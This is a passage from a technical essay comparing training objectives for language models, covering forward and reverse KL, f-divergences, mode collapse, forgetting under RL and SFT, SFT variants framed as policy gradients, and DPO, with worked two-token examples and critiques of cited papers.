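log( a/(1−a) ) = (2b − 1) log 49

and the same equation with a and b exchanged, where 49 is the ratio of AA to AB in the target. The uniform model is a solution but not a minimum. The two minima have a = b ≈ 0.976 and a = b ≈ 0.024, so the model writes either AA or BB 95 percent of the time, depending on where training started.

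| | Uniform model | Model that mostly writes AA |
|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.595 | 2.962 |
| Reverse KL | 1.273 | 0.669 |

The forward KL is large when the model rarely gives an answer that the target often gives, and the reverse KL is large when the model often gives an answer that the target rarely gives. Minimizing the reverse KL doesn't always concentrate the model on one mode. If AA is less than e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as AB, the uniform model is the only solution. With the target 0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4, AA is four times as likely as AB, so minimizing either KL gives the uniform model.

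If the second token may depend on the first, the model can start with A half the time and repeat its first token 98 percent of the time, which makes both divergences zero. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) make the same point with a two-peaked target in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*. Forward and reverse KL gave different results when they fitted a single bell curve, but not when every value had its own adjustable probability. Language models are closer to the second case because they condition each token on the earlier ones, though no real network can match every target.

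### f-divergences

Both KL directions belong to a larger family. Write p for the target and take any convex function f with f(1) = 0. The f-divergence is

D_f(π, p) = Σ_y p(y) f( π(y)/p(y) )

with an extra term for answers to which the target gives zero probability. Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, derived a training method, f-DPG, that can minimize any of these divergences using only the model's own answers. The gradient is

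E_π[ f′( π(y)/p(y) ) ∇ log π(y) ]

This has the form of a policy gradient with reward −f′(π/p), which, unlike an ordinary reward, changes as the model changes. The table gives this reward in terms of w = p/π, with its values for the uniform model in the example above.

| Divergence | f(t) | Reward | AA (w = 1.96) | AB (w = 0.04) | Forbidden answer (w = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | −log t | w | 1.96 | 0.04 | 0 |
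| Reverse KL | t log t | log w − 1 | −0.33 | −4.22 | −∞ |
| Total variation | ½ abs(1 − t) | ½ if w > 1, −½ if w < 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Jensen–Shannon | t log(2t/(t+1)) + log(2/(t+1)) | log((1 + w)/2) | 0.39 | −0.65 | −0.69 |

As with a prompt offset, only differences between these rewards matter. The reverse KL reward has no lower limit, so it strongly pushes the model away from answers that are very unlikely under the target. The forward KL reward can become very large for an answer that is likely under the target but unlikely under the model. For the independent model, the Jensen–Shannon divergence also leads to the uniform distribution. Total variation leads to a third kind of model, which gives the same token probability 0.7 at both positions.

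Go and colleagues compared these four divergences on thirteen tasks, such as reducing gender bias, keeping summaries factually consistent and writing code that compiles. No divergence was best on every task, and the differences between them persisted in models from 127 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Training on the Jensen–Shannon divergence often gave a lower forward KL than training on the forward KL itself. If training on the forward KL reached the exact optimum, no model in the same family could have a lower forward KL, so the advantage must come from how training proceeds. A likely reason is that a rare answer with a huge w makes the forward KL gradient noisy, while the Jensen–Shannon reward grows only with the logarithm of w.

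### Whose answers the model trains on

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) distinguishes the KL directions by whose samples each one uses. That fits the definitions and the most common algorithms. But f-DPG minimizes the forward KL on the model's own answers, so the divergence and the source of the answers are separate choices:

| | Answers from the target or another model | The model's own answers |
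|---|---|---|
| Forward KL | SFT | f-DPG with f = −log t |
| Reverse KL | RL on another model's answers, reweighted | KL-regularized RL, on-policy distillation |

In on-policy distillation, a student model writes the answers and a teacher model scores every token. *Distill Where You Fail* (Han, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses the teacher's log-probability minus the student's as each token's reward, so training minimizes the reverse KL. Switching to this method from SFT on the teacher's answers changes both the divergence and the source of the training answers, so comparing the two methods' results cannot show which change caused a difference.

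With correct reweighting, the source of the answers doesn't change the expected gradient, but it can greatly change the noise. If the independent model that mostly writes AA is trained on its own answers to minimize the forward KL, it writes BB about once in 1,700 answers, and each BB gets a weight of about 850. A batch of 100 answers has a 94 percent chance of containing no BB. If the answers came from the target, about half would be BB.

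For answers longer than one token, a training loss can sum the forward KL between the teacher's and student's next-token distributions along texts that the student generated. This sum differs from the forward KL between whole answers, which averages over the teacher's texts. Both have the same optimum if the student can represent any distribution and its texts reach every context that the teacher's texts can reach. A student with limited capacity will generally have a different optimum under each.

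Ke, Choudhury and colleagues had already classified imitation methods for robot control by divergence in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019). They connected behavioral cloning to forward KL, the adversarial method GAIL to Jensen–Shannon divergence, and the interactive method DAgger to total variation. They recommended reverse KL when demonstrations have several modes and any one will do. For example, if some drivers pass a tree on the left and others on the right, a limited model fitted to both may hit the tree.

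*A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) distinguishes imitation methods by what they compare as well as by KL direction. Behavioral cloning compares actions only in states the expert visited, while adversarial methods compare the states that the learner and the expert reach. In the paper's simulated control tasks, matching the states accounted for most of the adversarial methods' advantage over behavioral cloning.

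### Penalties other than the usual KL

A divergence also appears in RL as the penalty that holds the model near its reference. Changing this penalty changes the target itself. If the penalty is β D_f(π, π_ref), and every answer has positive probability at the optimum, then

r(y) = β f′( π(y)/π_ref(y) ) + λ

The normalizer λ makes the probabilities add up to one. It is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one answer's reward from another's. *Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) uses this to extend direct preference optimization (DPO) to other divergences, under the name f-DPO. Like ordinary DPO, f-DPO doesn't require computing the normalizer.

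The cancellation works for every pair of answers only if f′(t) falls to minus infinity as t approaches zero and the reference model gives every answer positive probability. Then no finite reward can drive an answer's probability to zero. The function f′ also has to be invertible, so that the reward determines the probability ratio. Both KL directions and Jensen–Shannon meet these conditions. Total variation doesn't, because its f′ takes only two values, and Wang and colleagues leave it for future work. The choice f(t) = (t − 1)² has an invertible f′, but f′(0) is only −2, so an answer with a low enough reward can have probability zero, which adds a term to its equation that doesn't cancel.

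In their experiments, the reverse KL penalty usually gave the best alignment with preferences but less varied output. Other penalties gave up some alignment for more variety.

For a forward KL penalty, β KL(π_ref, π), the formula gives

π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y))

In the two-token example with the reward given at the end and β = 1, the forward penalty gives AA, AB, BA and BB probabilities of about 0.607, 0.166, 0.113 and 0.113, compared with 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 under the usual penalty. The forward penalty also has no term for answers that have zero probability under the reference model. If one of those answers has a higher reward than every answer the reference model can produce, the optimum may give it positive probability, whereas its probability is always zero under the usual penalty.

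RL with a forward KL penalty doesn't generally behave like SFT. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that, except in trivial cases, its gradient isn't that of the forward KL to any fixed target. Only the penalty has changed direction, and the reward is still averaged over the model's own distribution.

### How the reward and β narrow the target

Even a perfect fit can lack variety if the target does. Under the usual penalty, the target's preference between two answers is

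log( π\*(y₁)/π\*(y₂) ) = log( π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂) ) + ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) )/β

GX-Chen and colleagues show that with equal reference probabilities and β = 0.001, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the higher-reward answer about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other under the target. They also show that if the rewards are equal, as for two correct answers to a math problem, the target keeps the reference model's ratio at every β. For example, if the reference model gives AA, AB, BA and BB the probabilities 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and a checker accepts AA and BB, then AA stays six times as likely as BB, however small β is.

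When both the rewards and the reference probabilities differ, β can determine which answer is more likely. In one of their examples, the answer with reward 1 has a reference log-probability of −5.95 and the answer with reward 0.75 has −4.05. The two are equally likely at β = 0.25/1.90 ≈ 0.132. The answer with the higher reward is more likely when β is below this value, and the answer with the higher reference probability is more likely when β is above it.

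This also settles an apparent disagreement about whether a KL penalty prevents collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum gives every answer positive probability and concludes that the model cannot collapse. The proof only rules out a probability of exactly zero. An answer could still have a probability of 10⁻⁴³, which is too small for it ever to appear in practice.

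GX-Chen and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-3B on a task where it had to choose 1 or 2 at random and received a reward of 1 for either number. In all but one of the ordinary RL runs, across several values of β and random seeds, the model ended up writing only one of the numbers. This was usually 1, which the base model was already more likely to write.

I'd expect the formula to explain only part of this result.

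When 1 and 2 earn equal rewards, the optimal policy keeps the reference model's ratio of 1s to 2s. A run that writes only 1 has overshot that ratio, unless the base model almost never wrote 2, and a run that settles on 2 has moved in the wrong direction. Random imbalances in small batches could plausibly cause both results when the KL penalty is too weak to correct them.

The proposed remedy, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), changes the target. Its anchor, z, is the answer most likely under the reference model among those above a reward threshold. MARA replaces the reward of every other answer y above the threshold with the anchor's reward plus β log(π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)). In the example with the checker, BB gets an extra β log 6, which makes AA and BB equally likely under the target. With MARA, the model wrote 1 and 2 about equally often in many runs of the number task. On creative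 prompts, Qwen3-1.7B gave 4.62 distinct kinds of answer on average with the forward KL version of MARA and 3.96 with GRPO, but a measure of diversity based on meaning showed no difference. MARA equalizes the probabilities of individual texts, so an idea that can be phrased in many ways still gets more probability in total.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes mode collapse to maximizing the average reward and describes the KL penalty as a countermeasure that needs careful tuning. It proposes dividing each answer's reward by the answer's probability under the model. If training treats r/π as a fixed reward, as policy gradients do, the gradient is Σ r(y) ∇ log π(y). For positive rewards, this is a forward KL gradient toward a target proportional to the reward, computed on the model's own answers, as in f-DPG. Holding r/π fixed is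 necessary because its average over the model's answers is the sum of all rewards, which doesn't depend on the model.

Fine-tuning with the reverse KL can even produce more varied output than ordinary SFT. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) introduced GEM in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*. GEM combines the reverse KL to the data distribution p with an entropy bonus of weight γ. In function space, its optimum is proportional to p^(1/(1+γ)). For the ten demonstrations and γ = 1, the probability of AA falls from 0.6 to 0.418 and the probability of BB rises from 0.1 to 0.171. They report more varied output than ordinary SFT at similar performance, on models from 3 to 70 billion parameters.

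So the rule that SFT covers modes and RL seeks them applies only to models that cannot match a given target. It doesn't explain why a particular RL model lacks variety, because at a low β, SFT on answers drawn from the same target would produce an equally narrow model.

### Forgetting earlier abilities

Two studies from 2025 found that RL forgets less than SFT. The rule suggests the opposite, because a method that concentrates on one mode should lose the others.

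In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared SFT with RL that had no KL penalty. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on math, science questions and tool use, and a robot model on picking up a can. They ran each method with dozens of settings and compared the best trade-offs between performance on the new task and on unrelated benchmarks. RL left the older abilities almost unchanged, while SFT reached similar scores on the new task only by losing some of those abilities.

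A small image experiment tested which quantities predict forgetting. A network learned to label digits as even or odd, with any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image. Forgetting on a second dataset followed KL(π₀, π), measured on the new task, where π₀ is the model before fine-tuning and π is the model after. A quadratic curve in this quantity explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting, compared with 93 percent for the opposite KL direction, 80 percent for total variation distance and at most 58 percent for measures of change in the weights. For the language models, a quadratic curve in KL(π₀, π) explained 71 percent.

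Their explanation is that many models can solve a new task, and RL finds one close to where it started. With rewards of 0 and 1, the always-correct model with the smallest KL(π, π₀) is the old model restricted to correct answers. Suppose the old model is the SFT model of the two-token example and the new task accepts answers that end in B. The closest solution writes AB two thirds of the time and BB one third, which gives a KL of 1.204. SFT on a demonstrator who always writes BB gives a KL of 2.303.

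Shenfeld and colleagues prove that policy gradients converge to the closest solution under certain regularity conditions. One condition is that the set of policies is convex, which isn't true for a neural network. The proof also uses the opposite KL direction from the one that best predicted forgetting. If the new model π is perfect and the old model π₀ sometimes made mistakes, KL(π₀, π) is infinite, so the proof cannot directly explain the forgetting curve.

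Two other experiments suggest that the training samples affect forgetting. In the digit task, SFT on the closest correct labels forgot even less than RL. On the science questions, an RL method that learned only from its own correct answers did about as well as GRPO, while a method that used other models' correct and incorrect answers resembled SFT. Learning from incorrect answers therefore wasn't the main reason RL forgot less than SFT.

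*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compares GRPO with SFT on a larger model's correct answers. The table gives the gain on the new task and the average drop on other tasks, in percentage points.

| Model and new task | SFT gain | SFT loss | GRPO gain | GRPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
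| Llama 3.1 8B, arithmetic | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, arithmetic | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference, except for Llama models trained on instructions.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the result with bell curves. When the model had a single peak, learning the new task reduced its overlap with the old knowledge by 0.70 under the reverse KL and by 0.64 under the forward KL, as the rule of thumb predicts. When the model started with a second peak near the new task, training with the reverse KL moved that peak and left the old one almost intact, while training with the forward KL reduced the overlap by 0.12. The two runs used different learning rates because the model failed to learn the new task with the forward KL at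 the lower rate. The model trained with the reverse KL also began to forget when the new task was farther away.

Their data only partly support the claim that KL divergence determines forgetting. Across the two smallest models and all tasks and methods, the correlation between divergence and forgetting was only 0.52. Training Qwen 2.5 1.5B with SFT on its own correct answers to knowledge questions produced a divergence of 3.0 and a loss of 14.0 points, while training it with GRPO on arithmetic produced a divergence of 34.9 and a loss of 0.9 points. Divergences on different tasks may not be comparable, since longer answers accumulate more divergence. But even within a single task, higher divergence sometimes accompanies less forgetting.

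The most puzzling result is that Llama 3.2 1B lost 34.6 points after SFT on its own correct answers to knowledge questions. Filtering the original model's answers for correctness gives samples from exactly the closest solution in *RL's Razor*, so this training should have caused little forgetting. When Chen and colleagues generated new answers at the start of each epoch, forgetting mostly disappeared in the Qwen models they tested. One possible explanation is that five sampled answers per prompt represent the target poorly, and repeated training on them pulls the model toward those particular texts. Training on many more answers, all from the original model, would help distinguish this explanation from a benefit of training on the current model's samples.

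## Supervised fine-tuning written as a policy gradient

SFT averages its updates over demonstrations, while RL averages over answers the model generates. Dividing by the model's own probabilities rewrites the SFT average as an average over the model's answers, which gives the SFT update the form of a policy gradient. Several recent training methods try to improve the reward that appears in this policy gradient.

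### The hidden reward

RL's update is the average of r(y) ∇ log π(y) over the model's answers. SFT's update for a demonstration y\* is ∇ log π(y\*). Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, rewrite it as

∇ log π(y\*) = E_π[ (1/π(y)) · 1[y = y\*] · ∇ log π(y) ]

The reward is 1 if the answer matches the demonstration y\* exactly and 0 otherwise. The model generates y\* with probability π(y\*), and the weight 1/π(y\*) cancels this probability in the expected gradient. If a prompt has several demonstrations, an answer's average reward is the fraction of them that match it.

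| Answer | Share of demonstrations | Weight at the reference model | Share × weight | Weight at the SFT solution | Share × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.6 | 4 | 2.4 | 1.67 | 1 |
| AB | 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 | 5 | 1 |
| BA | 0.1 | 4 | 0.4 | 10 | 1 |
| BB | 0.1 | 4 | 0.4 | 10 | 1 |

At the SFT solution, BA has a weight of 10 because the model writes it one time in ten. Every answer then has the same weighted reward, and a constant reward gives a policy gradient of zero, so training stops.

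The weighted reward is the ratio of the target probability to the model's, which Go and colleagues had already derived as the reward for minimizing the forward KL. Because this reward depends on the current model, the formula equates the gradients but not the objectives. If a developer fixed the weighted rewards at their values under the reference model, a model trained on them by RL without a penalty would end up always writing AA. If the rewards changed with the model, their average would be 1 for every model that gives all four answers nonzero probability, so there would be nothing to maximize.

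The formula alone doesn't support Wu and colleagues' claim that SFT generalizes poorly because the weight 1/π becomes huge when the demonstrated answer is unlikely. A weight of 10,000 on an answer that the model writes once in 10,000 attempts would make training very noisy if the updates used the model's own samples, but SFT takes the answer from the dataset. For a single token, the gradient of the SFT loss with respect to the logits has length at most √2, however unlikely the token is.

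### Dynamic fine-tuning

Wu and colleagues' method, dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), removes the weight by multiplying each token's loss by the token's current probability. Software treats this factor as a constant when it differentiates. Since π ∇ log π = ∇π, the update increases

Σ_demonstrations Σ_t π(a_t | s_t)

SFT increases the sum of the logarithms of the same probabilities, which gives it a different optimum. In the two-token example, let a be the probability that the first token is A. DFT's average score for that token is 0.8a + 0.2(1 − a), which is linear in a and highest at a = 1. The first DFT update from the reference model points in the same direction as SFT's and is half as large, but SFT stops at a = 0.8, while DFT continues to a = 1. The same happens to the second token, so DFT's final model always writes AA, and the four demonstrations of other answers have no influence on it.

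This is an improvement if the prompt has one right answer. Suppose A is the correct first step of a calculation and the two demonstrators who wrote B made a mistake. SFT trains the model to make that mistake as often as the demonstrators did, while DFT eliminates it. If most demonstrators had made the mistake, DFT would train the model to make it every time. When a prompt has many good answers, such as a request for a cat's name, DFT still trains the model to give only one. It also removes any information about how often the demonstrators disagreed.

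In long texts, most contexts occur only once in the data. SFT and DFT then have the same optimum, a probability of 1 for the demonstrated token, but approach it differently. If the model started with a = 0.01 in the two-token example, the gradient for the log-odds of A would be 0.79 under SFT and 0.006 under DFT. DFT barely learns tokens that have a low probability under the model. This is consistent with a limitation reported by Wu and colleagues. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, SFT raised accuracy from 31.24 to 36.62 percent, while DFT lowered it to 30.14 percent.

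The main comparison of DFT with SFT is in mathematics. It covers five models, each fine-tuned on 100,000 worked solutions from the NuminaMath dataset, and averages accuracy over five benchmarks. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 15.92% to 18.01% with SFT and to 31.58% with DFT, and DFT also beat SFT on the other four models. When trained on about 140,000 of its own correct answers, the same model reached 23.97% with SFT and 35.43% with DFT. It reached 32.00% with GRPO, which learned instead from new answers that the model generated during training.

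The DFT evaluation sampled all answers at temperature 1, which favors a method that concentrates probability. In the two-token example, the SFT model writes AA 60 percent of the time and the DFT model always does, but greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step, gives AA for both. Testing the models with greedy decoding would show how much of DFT's gain comes only from concentrating probability.

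The derivation also concerns whole answers, but training on the whole-answer version did not improve Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which scored 15.75, slightly below its score before training. This version weights each loss by the probability of the complete answer, which is about 10⁻²³ for 500 tokens that each have probability 0.9. The token-level version has a different objective and can favor different answers. If the ten demonstrations were three AAs, three ABs and four BAs, the whole-answer version would always write BA, the most common answer, while the token-level version would always start with A, as six of the ten demonstrations do.

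Gan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *GFT*, repeated the comparison, also with 100,000 NuminaMath examples. Two benchmarks appear in both papers:

| Model and benchmark | SFT, Wu and colleagues | DFT, Wu and colleagues | SFT, Gan and colleagues | DFT, Gan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, AMC 2023 | 18.75 | 38.13 | 31.25 | 36.40 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Minerva Math | 13.04 | 20.94 | 23.99 | 23.75 |
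| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, AMC 2023 | 26.09 | 45.00 | 41.88 | 51.09 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Minerva Math | 16.66 | 30.16 | 31.82 | 35.31 |

DFT's advantage shrank mainly because SFT did much better the second time. The untrained 1.5B model also scored higher on AMC 2023 (30.16 against 19.38), so the two groups probably evaluated their models differently.

### SFT as a lower bound on reward

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, connect the objectives instead of the gradients. Suppose a reference policy wrote the answers and someone kept only the successful ones. Let R be 1 for a success and 0 otherwise, and let u = π/π_ref. The model's average reward is then E_ref[ u R ]. For every positive u, u ≥ 1 + log u, so

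E_π[ R ] ≥ E_ref[ R log π ] + E_ref[ R (1 − log π_ref) ]

The last term doesn't depend on the model. The term before it is the SFT objective on the successful answers, multiplied by the reference policy's success rate. If R can take other positive values, the same term is reward-weighted SFT. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) notes that ordinary SFT is the special case with a fixed dataset and every reward equal to 1.

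The bound is tight, and its two sides have the same gradient, when the model gives every successful answer the same probability as the reference policy does. If a model trains on its own filtered answers, its first SFT step is therefore a policy-gradient step, but later steps differ. The bound is generally loose from the start if the answers come from people or another model.

Maximizing the bound can also maximize the reward, even when the bound is loose. Suppose the reference model of the two-token example writes the answers and a checker accepts AA and AB. At the start, both the reward and the bound are 0.5. SFT on the accepted answers produces a model that writes each of them half the time. Its reward is 1, the highest possible, but the bound is only 0.847. A model that always writes AA also earns a reward of 1, but its bound is minus infinity. The looseness matters when a network cannot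 fit all the successful answers, because SFT still trains it to cover them all, even though always writing one of them would earn the full reward.

Without a checker, every demonstrated answer counts as a success. All four answers appear among the ten demonstrations, so every two-token model gets a reward of 1, which RL cannot improve. The bound is 1 − KL(frequencies, π), which rises from 0.703 at the reference model to 1 at the SFT solution. SFT matches the demonstrators' proportions only because it maximizes this bound.

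### Importance-weighted and anchored SFT

Qin and Springenberg tighten the bound with an auxiliary distribution q. They apply the same inequality to π/q, which gives each successful answer a weight of q/π_ref in the SFT loss. Moving q closer to the current model tightens the bound, but it also makes the weights vary more and training noisier. Qin and Springenberg therefore keep the weights from becoming extreme. As training proceeds, this method, importance-weighted SFT, gives more weight to successful answers that the model has become more likely to produce.

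The reported scores for iw-SFT are 66.7 percent on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition and 64.1 percent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Both are higher than the scores for SFT on the same data. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. The released model has 32 billion parameters, according to the code page *Importance Weighted Supervised Fine Tuning (iw-SFT)*.

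*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025) shows that whole-answer DFT corresponds to one choice of q. It claims that DFT's bound is strictly tighter than SFT's whenever the model gives the demonstrations unequal probabilities. But the bounds it displays omit the constant terms, which depend on q. At the SFT solution of the two-token example, with every answer counted as a success, the expressions without constants are −0.70 for DFT and −1.09 for SFT. With the constants, they are 0.83 and 1. The true reward is 1, so SFT has the tighter bound.

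Their practical objection to DFT is sounder. As training proceeds, DFT concentrates on a shrinking part of the data, and the model drifts from the original. Anchored SFT adds a penalty of 0.05 × KL(π_base, π) to the DFT loss, where π_base is the original model. In the two-token example, this gives A a probability of 0.96 as the first token, compared with 1 under DFT and 0.8 under SFT.

Zhu, Su and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on medical exam questions and averaged its accuracy on three medical benchmarks. The original model scored 31.38.

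| Training examples | SFT | SFT with the same kind of penalty | DFT | Anchored SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 33.37 | 30.95 | 29.19 | 42.03 |
| 30,000 | 36.02 | 31.33 | 33.14 | 42.01 |
| 100,000 | 35.71 | 31.85 | 38.06 | 39.98 |

With 10,000 examples, DFT did worse than the original model, much as it did on factual questions in Wu and colleagues' test, but with 100,000 it overtook SFT. Adding the penalty to SFT made SFT worse, so the penalty alone doesn't explain the gain from anchoring. In mathematics, with Qwen2.5-7B, DFT scored slightly higher than anchored SFT at 30,000 examples and about four points lower at 100,000.

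The gains did not carry over reliably to Gan and colleagues' experiments. On average across their six math benchmarks, anchored SFT scored five points higher than SFT on Qwen2.5-Math-7B but three points lower on the 1.5B model. On Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, both methods left the model worse than before training.

### Limiting the size of each change

*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Xie et al., 2025) keeps SFT's constant reward and adds a limit from PPO. For each demonstrated token, it maximizes the smaller of π/π_old and 1.28, where π is the model's probability for the token and π_old is the probability under a recent copy of the model. Once a token's probability has risen by 28 percent since the last copy, its gradient is zero until the next copy. A token that starts at a probability of 0.001 needs about 25 copies to reach 0.5 if no step overshoots the limit. Just after each copy, the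 gradient is exactly SFT's, so training can still stop at the demonstrators' distribution, unlike with DFT.

They trained two models on long mathematical solutions and tested them on six math benchmarks and seven others. They then continued with RL.

| | Qwen2.5-7B, math | Qwen2.5-7B, other | Llama-3.1-8B, math | Llama-3.1-8B, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 37.98 | 59.85 | 20.11 | 52.70 |
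| SFT | 47.99 | 57.90 | 36.80 | 50.49 |
| Proximal SFT | 46.98 | 61.26 | 35.93 | 59.25 |
| SFT, then RL | 52.40 | 59.90 | 40.53 | 53.19 |
| Proximal SFT, then RL | 53.31 | 64.06 | 41.77 | 61.96 |

Proximal SFT scored about a point lower than SFT in mathematics but preserved other abilities better. Much of its advantage in those other abilities comes from one benchmark, IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about format. Without IFEval, the advantage before RL falls from 3.4 to 0.8 points for Qwen and from 8.8 to 4.2 for Llama.

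### Two corrections that point in opposite directions

Gan and colleagues' group fine-tuning (GFT) starts from the same formula as DFT but cancels the weight 1/π only for tokens whose probability is below a threshold. It also replaces the single demonstration with eight answers to each prompt: one demonstration, three answers from a 72-billion-parameter teacher and four from the model itself. Each answer's reward is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, so training lowers the probability of answers that score below average.

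On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, GFT averaged 54.9 over the six benchmarks, compared with 49.7 for DFT, 49.4 for GRPO and 46.8 for SFT. GFT used 10,000 prompts and SFT 100,000, but GFT had eight answers per prompt, so the difference in the amount of text was smaller. Adding the teacher's answers to SFT raised its average by only one point, so they don't account for most of GFT's gain. On DeepSeekMath-7B, GFT's advantage over SFT was only 1.2 points, and without the teacher's answers GFT scored a point lower than SFT.

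Wen, He et al. (2026) draw a nearly opposite correction from the same comparison with RL in *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning*. Before each update, the model attempts the prompt twice, and the method multiplies the SFT loss by the share of failed attempts. Prompts it fails both times get the most weight, whereas DFT gives the least weight to tokens to which the model assigns low probability. Every demonstration of a prompt gets the same weight, so the method changes how much the model learns from each prompt but not the proportions among answers to the same prompt.

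Wen and colleagues say that their update is a surrogate, not an algebraic identity. They replace the model's success rate with 1 in one place in the policy gradient and keep it in another. On Qwen3-1.7B, their method scored 57.4 on the MATH-500 benchmark, compared with 52.2 for SFT, 59.4 for GRPO and 56.4 for the original model. On the 0.6B model, it tied with SFT at 24.2, far behind GRPO's 36.2. Two opposite weightings can both beat SFT, which suggests that the policy-gradient formula doesn't determine how to improve SFT.

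### SFT as implicit reward learning

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, derive SFT from a different starting point. They look for the model that minimizes a divergence from the demonstrators plus β KL(π, π_ref), and choose total variation as the divergence. Written with a reward, the problem becomes

maximize over r: E_demonstrations[ r ] − max_π { E_π[ r ] − β KL(π, π_ref) }

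This is inverse RL with a KL penalty. If r can be any function, the solution is maximum likelihood, by the same argument as for the entropy version. But total variation requires every reward to lie between −½ and ½. Wang and colleagues include such a restriction early in their proof but drop it when they derive the SFT loss. Without the restriction, the divergence is no longer total variation, because it is zero if the model matches the demonstrators exactly and infinite otherwise. Using that divergence assumes the conclusion.

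The restriction changes the result in the two-token example, with each answer treated as one action. At β = 1, the true optimum gives AA, AB, BA and BB probabilities of 0.46, 0.20, 0.17 and 0.17. The optimum equals the SFT solution only if β is at most 1/ln 6 ≈ 0.56, when the allowed range of rewards is wide enough to reproduce the demonstrators' proportions. Even then, the losses differ.

Wang and colleagues also observe that log π_ref disappears from the gradient of the SFT loss. They conclude that SFT lacks the KL term that would keep the trained model near the original, and recommend a smaller learning rate to compensate. They lowered the SFT learning rate from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁶ for Llama-3-8B and to 10⁻⁶ for Mistral-7B, then trained both models with DPO at unchanged settings. On AlpacaEval 2, which compares answers with those of a strong model and corrects for length, the win rate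 rose from 17.3 to 19.4 percent for Llama and from 15.6 to 21.5 percent for Mistral. When a different preference method followed SFT, Mistral's score on the Arena-Hard benchmark fell from 22.6 to 14.9 with the lower rate.

The learning-rate result may be useful, but it is weak evidence for the theory. A smaller rate only reduces how far the model moves in a fixed number of steps and leaves the optimum of the SFT loss unchanged. The advice would make equal sense to someone who knew nothing about implicit rewards but suspected that the usual rate was too high.

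## The reward implied by a fine-tuned model and its reference

KL-regularized RL turns a reward into a model, the target distribution π\*. Solving the target formula for the reward turns the model back into a reward:

r(y) = β log( π\*(y)/π_ref(y) ) + β log Z

The first term is the log-ratio reward. Anyone with access to both models can compute it by adding up the answer's token log-probabilities under each. The second term is an offset that depends only on the prompt.

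In the two-token example, with β = 1 and the reward given at the end, each log-ratio is ln 2.5 ≈ 0.916 below the true reward:

| Answer | Reference model | Optimal model | Log-ratio reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.875 | 1.792 |
| AB | 0.25 | 0.2 | −0.223 | 0.693 |
| BA | 0.25 | 0.1 | −0.916 | 0 |
| BB | 0.25 | 0.1 | −0.916 | 0 |

### Direct preference optimization

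In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers usually fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of answers, then run KL-regularized RL on that reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* how to do both in one supervised step.

The reward model usually relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption that people prefer answer y₁ to y₂ with probability σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Only the difference between the two rewards matters, so the offset β log Z cancels. Replacing each reward with its log-ratio gives the DPO loss for a comparison that y_w won and y_l lost:

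−log σ( β log( π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w) ) − β log( π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l) ) )

People who choose according to the true rewards in the table would pick AA over AB 75 percent of the time and AA over BA 86 percent of the time. The optimal model's log-ratios give the same probabilities, so the model minimizes the expected loss.

Each update raises the winner's log-probability and lowers the loser's, with a weight equal to the probability that the current log-ratios give to the opposite result. At the optimum, a comparison that AA wins against AB has weight 0.25, and one that AB wins has weight 0.75. AA wins three times as often as AB, so the updates cancel on average. Rafailov and colleagues found that training without these weights could cause the model to degenerate.

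For whole answers, restricting rewards to log-ratios loses no generality, because subtracting β log Z from any reward gives the log-ratio of that reward's optimal policy to the reference. The DPO loss of each candidate policy therefore equals the reward-model loss of the matching reward. DPO and RLHF then have the same optimum if the reward model can represent the same rewards and RL finds the exact optimal policy.

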